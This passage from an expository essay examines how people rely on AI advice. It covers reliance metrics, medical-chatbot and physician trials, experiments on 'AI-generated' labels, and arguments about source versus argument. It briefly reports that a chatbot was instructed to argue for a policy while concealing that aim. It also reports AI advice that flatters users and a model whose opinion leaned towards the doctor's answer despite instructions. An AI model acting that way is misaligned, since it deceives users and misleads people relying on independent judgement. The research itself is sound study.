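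Ann would have done better to accept every answer, which would have given her 70. If a user has no idea which answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow the AI on every question if it is more accurate than she is, and otherwise to ignore it. Accepting only some of its answers makes sense only if she has some ability to tell which are correct, and discrimination measures that ability.

In practice, people can be poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. Overall, they accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice on about 64% of trials. If they had overridden the AI on the same number of trials chosen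 at random, that figure would have been about 60%, and if they had never overridden it, 75%.

The experiment also compared four interfaces. Participants did the right thing on 61.8% of trials with the plainest interface and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest, they were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice. Following the AI more often raised their score because the AI was usually right, and would have lowered it if the AI had usually been wrong.

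### Counting switches to correct advice separately from resistance to wrong advice

Much of this research borrows a design from studies of human advice, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and is how far people move towards the advice. If someone's first guess is 100, the advice is 200 and the final answer is 150, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice.

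Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do. Their definition of appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts in its review of the field, has two parts: people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and they must act on the difference. The measures use only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's differ and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes. A person who began wrong can switch to the AI's correct answer or stay wrong, and a person who began right can keep her answer or switch to the AI's wrong one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

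- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which she began wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept ÷ all cases in which she began right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never does has the reverse. Someone who switches at random on, say, 70% of disagreements has a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches without regard to who is right, so a total above 100% is a sign that the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

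Neither rate, nor their total, determines how many questions a person gets right. The 90% chatbot in the table gives a person 36 chances to gain from switching and 6 chances to lose. Suppose Carla switches on 30 of the 36 and keeps 2 of her 6 correct answers, while Dina switches on only 18 of the 36 but keeps all 6. Carla's rates are 83% and 33%, and Dina's are 50% and 100%. Dina is better at telling when the chatbot is right, but she rejects so much good advice that she finishes with 78 correct answers to Carla's 86. With the coin-toss chatbot, the same rates would give Carla about 57 and Dina 70. We therefore need both rates and the number of cases behind each. An RSR based on six cases can easily be due to chance, and the more accurate the AI, the fewer such cases there are.

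### How much of the loss is misplaced trust?

Measures of this kind judge each choice by how it turned out. Suppose the woman follows the 90% chatbot over her own 60% hunch, and the chatbot is wrong this time. She made the better bet, but the usual definition counts it as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging by outcomes leads researchers to contradict themselves. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers examine the errors, they find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

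Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then calculate three scores:

- The baseline, R₀, comes from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better overall.
- The benchmark, R, comes from choosing between the two answers optimally in each case.
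- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score available to someone with the same reliance level as the real person.

The gap between R and R₀, written Δ, is the most that combining the human's answers with the AI's can add. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − her actual score) / Δ

Reliance loss is the accuracy a user loses by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what she loses by siding with it on the wrong questions. For the user who is 60% sure on half of her questions and 95% sure on the rest, R₀ is 90% and R is 92.5%. To reach 92.5%, she has to side with the AI in 75% of their disagreements, specifically all those where she was unsure. If she sides with it in 75% of disagreements chosen at random, she scores only about 87%. She still sides with the AI as often as she should,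 so her reliance loss is zero and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied this to earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and others, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team found that participants working with the AI did better than either the participants or the AI alone, and suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss. The benchmark was optimistic because Guo and colleagues calculated it from the same data they were judging, but they reached the same conclusions with a more conservative version.

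A second experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that their judgements added almost nothing, and someone who always followed the AI would have done nearly as well as the ideal decision-maker. In such a setting, it is reasonable to try to raise users' trust, and their ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers hardly matters. That ability matters most where the person and the AI are good at different things. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to tell which situation applies, by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker who already has the human decisions could gain from the AI's predictions, and vice versa.

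### Accurate models whose users did badly

So far the user has received a clear answer to a clear question, but in conversation with a chatbot she must also ask the right question and find the answer in the reply. The best evidence on this comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios that people might face at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

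When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model chose the right action about as often as those using one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

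Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the models had mentioned a relevant condition. One came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The models had scored roughly 60 points higher than the participants. About 26 of those points correspond to conversations in which no relevant condition came up, and about 34 to conversations in which one did but the participant failed to name it. The split is approximate because a participant could also name a relevant condition that never appeared in the conversation.

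Distrust of a correct answer can't explain the first 26 points, because there was no correct answer yet to distrust. Incomplete questions explain some of those points. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. One person with the symptoms of gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

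Participants seem to have been willing to use the models' suggestions but had trouble telling which were right, which would explain the 34 points lost later better than distrust would. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They left out many of the models' suggestions, yet their lists were only slightly more accurate. If they had distrusted the chatbot altogether, they would have had little reason to keep any of its suggestions.

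Bean and colleagues didn't isolate distrust, and they mention aversion to algorithms only as something for others to investigate. There was little sign of distrust in their survey afterwards, where participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. Distrust may have played some part earlier in the conversation, since one participant deliberately held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions. Rejected correct suggestions could account for at most roughly 34 of the 60 points, and distrust probably explains only a small part of those 34.

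The participants used the models in late 2024, and those models are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they don't know whether users will benefit. They tried replacing the participants with another copy of GPT-4o, which played the patient and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. That is a third lower than the models' rate when they had the full scenario, even though algorithm aversion wasn't a factor. But the simulated results for naming conditions didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so they are a poor guide to how a better model would change human scores.

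### Doctors with GPT-4

In an earlier trial, GPT-4 didn't clearly help doctors, even though they know which symptoms to mention and can judge a diagnosis when they see one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

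We can't tell from the trial how often the doctors saw a correct diagnosis and rejected it, because it had no group that saw GPT-4's best answer and then had to accept or reject it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts might explain the doctors' results. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts and included the whole case each time. The doctors wrote their own prompts under time pressure, and only 8 of the 50 used a language model every week.

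A later trial made it much easier for doctors to question the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians paste each case into a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted in their answers, and received a comparison of the two assessments with comments on where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's assessment and 82% afterwards. The preprint gives both 87% and 90% as the AI's score on its own, and its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

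This fits the idea that poor questions explained much of the earlier gap, though Everett and colleagues also gave the doctors a demonstration and a different kind of reply, so it's unclear which change helped. Distrust seems to have been a minor problem. Before the trial, 91% of the doctors said they were open to using AI for complex reasoning. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The figures don't show in how many of the 83 unchanged cases the doctor rejected good advice.

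The trial also gives an example of the overlap that worries Amin and colleagues. Everett's team had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The transcripts suggested that its opinion instead leaned towards what the doctor had already written. A doctor who took its agreement as confirmation would have been counting her own opinion twice.

Results also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to manage a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

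Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence that doctors can also accept too much AI advice. In one trial, physicians with training in AI were still misled when the model's advice was wrong. Sánchez treats this as a preliminary finding from a single study, but it suggests that persuading these doctors to trust the model more would lead them to accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. To isolate the effect of distrust, an experiment would have to give everyone the same text and change only what they believe about its source.

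## Do people believe the same correct content less when told that an AI wrote it?

To find out how much people care about the source of an answer, researchers take one text and tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, assigning readers to the groups at random. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with two very short stories, calls this a "pure attribution design". Any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance. If researchers instead compared a pharmacist's advice with a chatbot's, readers might prefer the pharmacist's simply because it was clearer.

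In some experiments, readers rate how accurate or credible the text is. In others, they rate how much they like it or say whether they would follow its advice. A few experiments record what people believe before and after reading. Labeling the text as AI-written could change one of these measures without changing the others, so a finding that people "trust AI less" can refer to any of them.

### Health advice

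Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In the scenarios about diet and chest pain, readers rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. They also rated whether the person should take the advice on a scale from 1 to 4, with averages of 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. As a share of each scale's range, the advice labeled as AI scored 8–10% lower on credibility but only about 5% lower on whether the person should take it.

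Half of the readers saw accurate advice that went against common expectations, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting down on carbohydrates. They rated its credibility 3.12, compared with 3.46 for advice that sounded right. The advice therefore lost about as much credibility for being surprising as it did for coming from an AI.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar effect in two earlier experiments. The 2,280 participants read the same four exchanges, on topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux, with the replies attributed to a doctor, an AI, or an AI working with a doctor. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a doctor had edited and checked them. In the first experiment, readers found the advice less reliable when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came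 from a doctor. The average ratings differed by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the doctor group would rate the advice above a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean that the label made no difference.

In the second experiment, readers were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved (*d* of at least 0.31). Reis and colleagues then offered them a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and about 19% saved the link in both the doctor group and the AI group. Saving a link takes much less commitment than following medical advice, but it was the only behavior the experiment measured.

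### Do labels change what people believe?

Most researchers who study persuasion have found that an AI label makes little difference to how much people's beliefs change. The experiments on health advice didn't measure changes in belief.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But the label told people almost nothing new, since between 98% and 99% of each group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The similar increases therefore don't show that people didn't care whether they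 were talking to an AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy. The written format made the message's origin harder to guess, and in the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The messages raised support for the policies, such as paying college athletes, by an average of 9.74 points. Readers who thought an expert AI had written the message moved 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

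That result is also compatible with the AI label making messages modestly less persuasive. A drop of 1.04 points is about a tenth of the messages' persuasive effect, which is similar to the drop in credibility that Landrum and colleagues found. Gallegos and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less persuasion to 0.80 points more. When they removed readers who hadn't believed the label, the estimated gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older readers responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

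Policy messages are only indirectly relevant to correct answers, since a reader can reject a policy without being wrong about any fact. Two experiments on conspiracy theories are more relevant, but their results conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o then argued against it. Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Introducing the model as an "expert" rather than as an AI made no detectable difference.

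Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to make corrections more persuasive, because people might feel less defensive when a machine corrected them. They recruited 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate each of them about a pandemic conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is an obvious authority on viruses, so greater expertise is an unlikely explanation. Participants regarded the supposed human as more neutral, and the difference in belief change seemed to result from that impression.

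Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers handled participants who suspected the deception. Only 45% of Boissin's "expert" group wrote something that clearly showed they believed the expert was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Including the suspicious participants could hide a real effect, though Boissin and colleagues still found no difference after excluding them. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could exaggerate the effect if the people who remained were unusually easy to persuade. If those 87 had changed as little as the AI group did, the average drop in the human group would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If they hadn't changed at all, it would have been about 9, and the advantage over the AI label could have been due to chance.

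Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People may care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and they may have become more wary of chatbots since Boissin's team collected its data. The experiments can't separate these explanations. It seems that an AI label sometimes makes a correction less effective, particularly on health, but that the corrections in both experiments moved people towards the truth even with that label.

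### Why ratings can fall while beliefs stay the same

As this table shows, few researchers have measured both what people say about a text and what they take from that same text, so it is too early to conclude that labels affect only the first. The table gives the effect of an AI label compared with a human label or, for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, with no label. A dash means that the experiment reported no such comparison.

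| | Judged accuracy or credibility | Willingness to follow or share | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Lower | Lower | – |
| Reis and colleagues | Lower | Lower | – |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | – | – | No meaningful difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | – | – | No clear difference |
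| Ballot and colleagues | – | – | Smaller |

Gallegos and colleagues found that the label had no clear effect on any of the three. The contrast between ratings and beliefs therefore comes mostly from comparing studies of health advice with studies of political argument.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) provides better evidence. In its experiment, people received advice from an AI that tended to flatter them. A plain AI label had no detectable effect on how they saw the AI. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust a little (*d* of about 0.1 to 0.2) and made them less likely to say they would return, but had limited effect on how far the advice swayed them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early case in which readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source was less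 competent, but didn't think less of the advice and were just as willing to use it.

A rating of credibility is partly a rating of the source, so a label can plausibly change it directly, but a label changes a belief only if it alters how someone weighs what she has read. The persuasion experiments mostly used messages full of facts and arguments, which readers could assess for themselves without relying as much on the source's reputation. If the woman with the two medicines gets only a bare "no", she has no argument to weigh. Her estimate of the chance of an interaction, which rose from 20% to about 83% when she trusted the source at 95%, should rise only to about 69% if a label lowers her trust to 90%. None of these experiments tested one-word answers, so their results may understate how much a label would affect her belief.

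Willingness to follow advice depends only partly on belief, because it also depends on whether acting feels safe or easy to justify. Someone might believe a chatbot's advice about chest pain and still want a nurse to confirm it. In the experiments on health advice, readers judged what a fictional patient should do, or how willing they would be to follow the advice in that patient's place. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

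How much people like something need not depend on whether it is true. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that 565 participants in one study rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful if they thought an AI had made them. People may admire effort or skill and feel cheated when a machine supplied it, but a correct answer about medicines is no less informative because it took no effort to write.

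Labels can also reduce how much people learn from a text. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference abstract on an experiment with 1,500 people, reports that readers who were told at the start that an AI had produced a public-health message retained 17% less of its information. Someone who pays less attention to a text can miss a correct statement without rejecting it.

### Is it a mistake to discount the AI's answer?

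In an attribution experiment, the text is the same under every label, but readers don't know that, so they have to rely on what the label usually indicates. If chatbots give wrong medical advice more often than nurses do, it is reasonable to be less confident in a sentence attributed to a chatbot than in the same sentence attributed to a nurse. These experiments can measure how much the AI label lowers readers' confidence, but they can't establish how much it should. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about research on labels: if researchers use only human-made material, they can't estimate the effect of the actual source.

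If people have good reason to believe AI-labeled content less, the effect should depend on what the label implies about reliability. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the second, the label lowered ratings when participants learned that the AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they got no explanation. It had no detectable effect when they learned that the AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. This pattern is consistent with a worry about unsupervised automation, which seems reasonable.

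In medical experiments, the discount seems harder to justify. Reis and colleagues found that people discounted advice from an AI and a doctor together as much as advice from an AI alone. This could make sense if readers assume that doctors barely check what the AI writes, but otherwise a doctor's involvement should make the advice more credible. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, found that people rated doctors as less competent even when the doctors used AI only for administration. Using software to book appointments has little bearing on whether a diagnosis is right, so this looks more like a general dislike of AI than an estimate of reliability.

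Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for a particular policy and conceal that aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. Someone who knows that a source is arguing for one side has good reason to suspect that it has left out evidence for the other, but knowing only that the source is an AI doesn't give her that reason.

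A second way to judge the discount is to check whether it is larger for bad content than for good. Three of the experiments used texts that varied in quality, which makes this comparison possible.

Altay and Gilardi's first experiment used 16 news stories, half of them true, with headlines by journalists and by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, while labelling a headline as false lowered them by 9.33, so people evidently didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and about the same for ChatGPT's headlines and journalists' headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate.

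If an AI label lowers belief in true and false headlines equally, it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Its effect on how accurate their beliefs are depends on how many of the headlines are true. Suppose the label lowers a reader's confidence in every headline by 3 points. If half are true, she ends up as close to the truth on average as before. If nine in ten are true, she ends up 2.4 points further away on average, because her confidence moves 3 points away from the truth on nine headlines and 3 points closer on one.

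Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* found a worse pattern in an experiment with 433 people. Participants rated eight science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 had written the posts, four accurate and four false, from an official list of debunked rumours. According to The Debrief, the AI label made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible. A reader who thought that AI made true and false claims look alike might have reason to move both ratings towards the middle, but she would still have become worse at telling them apart. Eight posts are too few to show that the same would happen with other material.

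The third experiment found the opposite. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Participants rated the sound comments about equally whatever the label. They gave the fallacious ones an average of 3.35 out of 5 when the label said "human", 2.53 when it said "AI", and 2.40 when there was no label. Compared with no label, the human label made people more lenient towards bad arguments, while the AI label didn't make them harsher. People also spent less time on comments labelled as human. If that is right, the comparison between "human" and "AI" in many of these experiments may partly measure misplaced confidence in people. However, the effect is much larger than in most research on labels, and other teams should repeat the experiment before anyone relies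 on it.

The three results may differ because readers could find the fallacies by reading the comments, but could check the headlines and science posts only against what they already knew. Suspicion helps when the text contains a flaw that readers can detect. Otherwise it only lowers their confidence, and if the answer is correct, they are worse off for neglecting good advice.

To find out how large the discount should be, researchers would have to collect real answers from chatbots and nurses, including mistakes, and have experts grade them. They could then show readers the answers with correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. If correct labels brought readers' confidence closer to the experts' grades than no labels did, the discount would be justified for that kind of question and those sources. None of the experiments on health advice did this, since each used a fixed set of texts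 whose quality was unrelated to the label.

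## Once the argument is on the page, does it matter who produced it?

Discounting an AI's answer makes most sense when the reader has nothing else to go on. Suppose the woman with the two medicines asks the chatbot why she shouldn't combine them. It replies that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the other, so the other builds up in her blood. A pharmacist can check each step against what she knows about the two drugs. If every step holds, it is hard to see why she should care whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote it. The woman can't check the steps herself because she doesn't know whether that enzyme breaks down either drug.

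### Screening off

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, compares two pairs of speakers. The first pair are Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks and gives no reasons. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. The second pair, David and Ernie, each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith. Each says this is the best explanation he could give to anyone. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

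The two pairs differ once Arthur learns more. If Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry's fame gives him a minor advantage at best. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David keeps his large advantage. A listener who knows how eminent a speaker is still wants to hear the argument, but once he fully knows it, the speaker's eminence adds little. This assumes that Arthur can follow the arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises".

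Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, you should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, you should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change your estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

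Arguments and experts fit the same pattern. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that good arguments exist somewhere. Once you have the arguments themselves, the opinion adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He doesn't think this ever holds exactly. A good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and reading her argument won't reveal what a lesser authority would have missed. Judging a single step may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's fifty extra years of experience.

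### How good does the reader's check have to be?

The equation describes a reader who can assess the whole argument, and most readers can assess only some of it. Suppose source A's arguments are sound 90% of the time and source B's 50%, where a sound argument has true premises and no faulty steps. A reader inspects each argument. She never rejects a sound one, and she catches a flawed one with probability *d*. If *p* is the share of a source's arguments that are sound, then an argument that passes her inspection is sound with probability

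*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

| Chance of catching a flaw (*d*) | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The more flaws a reader can catch in an argument, the less its source matters. If she catches every flaw, she can ignore the source, and if she catches none, she has only the sources' records to go on. If she catches about eight flaws in nine, she can be as confident in an argument from B that passes her check as in an unchecked one from A.

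Passing the inspection multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1/(1 − *d*), whoever produced it. A's odds start at 9 to 1 and B's at 1 to 1. At *d* = 0.9, they rise to 90 to 1 and 10 to 1. A's odds remain nine times B's for every value of *d* below 1, so an imperfect check never makes the source completely irrelevant. The source matters less after the check only because both arguments are then likely to be sound. Even at *d* = 0.9, about one in 11 of B's arguments that pass is flawed, compared with one in 91 of A's, a difference that a pharmacist who relied on hundreds of such explanations would notice.

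These are the chances that the argument is sound. The conclusion is at least as likely to be true, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the reader never rejects a sound argument, but real readers sometimes do. If she does so with probability *f*, passing her inspection multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). With *f* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, the probability that B's argument is sound rises only from 50% to 58%. If *f* equals *d*, her verdict is no evidence of whether the argument is sound, however many faults she finds.

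The value of *d* can also differ between the two sources. Mistakes may be harder to spot when the writer is persuasive or the text is long. If the reader catches half of A's flaws but only a tenth of B's, an argument from B that passes her check is just 53% likely to be sound. The source then affects both how often the arguments are flawed and how often she notices.

She may also misjudge her own ability. If she thinks she catches 90% of flaws but catches only 30%, she will be 91% confident in an argument from B when she should be only 59% confident. In 2024 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that audiences for popular cranks make this mistake, believing they know enough to follow the technical arguments when they don't. A partial reading can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

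### Reasons that never reach the page

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the essay's first comment. He argued that full technical arguments, presented to people who can follow them, exist only in a few fields, and that even when someone seems to give one, it is often a small fraction of what convinced them.

People have some evidence that they could not write down if they tried. An experienced pharmacist may be uneasy about a combination of drugs because patients who took it came back unwell, though she can no longer say which patients or when. The argument she gives may be weak, but her unease is still evidence even after we have read her argument, because it came from seeing those patients.

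Yudkowsky accepted the point but thought that people usually give authority too much credit when they can partly assess the arguments. He argued that experts copy one another's opinions and that mathematical errors go unnoticed. But he also thought that nobody should believe a layman's plausible words over mathematics they can't follow. And he thought there are so many relevant observations on global warming that people would do even worse by checking the evidence themselves than by deciding which authority to trust.

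Hanson's objection applies more strongly to a chatbot's explanations than to Ernie's. Ernie assures Arthur that his argument includes every step behind his belief, so if the argument is bad, Arthur can conclude that Ernie has no better reason. A chatbot's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose the 95% chatbot correctly answers "no" but cites an enzyme that the pharmacist knows has nothing to do with either drug. If it gives bad explanations as often with right answers as with wrong ones, the bad explanation is no evidence about whether this answer is right, and the chatbot's record supports the answer as much as before.

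More plausibly, the AI gives bad explanations more often when its answer is wrong. If bad explanations accompany 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, seeing one lowers the chance that this answer is right from 95% to about 83%. That is a good reason to look the drugs up. Throwing the answer out would be a mistake, though a pharmacist used to judging colleagues by their reasons might well do so.

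### Arguments that a reader can't assess

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends people who refuse to be argued into things. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He stopped going back and forth when he read other crackpot writers. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but they couldn't all be right, because they traced the story of Noah's Flood to different events, including the fall of Atlantis and a meteor strike. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

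Sound and flawed arguments passed Alexander's inspection equally often, so passing it was no evidence that an argument was sound. He concludes that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep the opinion he started with. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and distrusts it mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also admits that this caution has a drawback. People who lack it are more likely to fall for a Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

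The woman with the two medicines is in much the same position. The explanation about the liver enzyme sounds right to her, but so would a wrong one about some other enzyme. Even if the explanation is sound, she should treat it as if the chatbot had just said "no", and raise her estimate that the drugs interact only as far as the chatbot's record justifies. The explanation may still be very useful to her pharmacist.

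Alexander sets the arguments aside so that he can follow the professors, whose standing he takes as a reason to believe them. His advice therefore doesn't support ignoring the source as well. If a user distrusts the chatbot's fluent explanation and therefore also disregards its record of being right 95% of the time, she discards the only evidence she could use.

She can also do what Alexander did with his crackpots. She could start a new conversation and ask the chatbot for the best case that the two drugs are safe together. If she finds that case just as convincing, she has learned that she can't rely much on her own judgement of such arguments.

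### Who stands behind the words?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), published on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and how she should deal with the person who published it, depend on the process that produced it. He is answering the objection that the thinking behind a text doesn't matter once the reader has the text, since two people who think quite differently could publish identical words.

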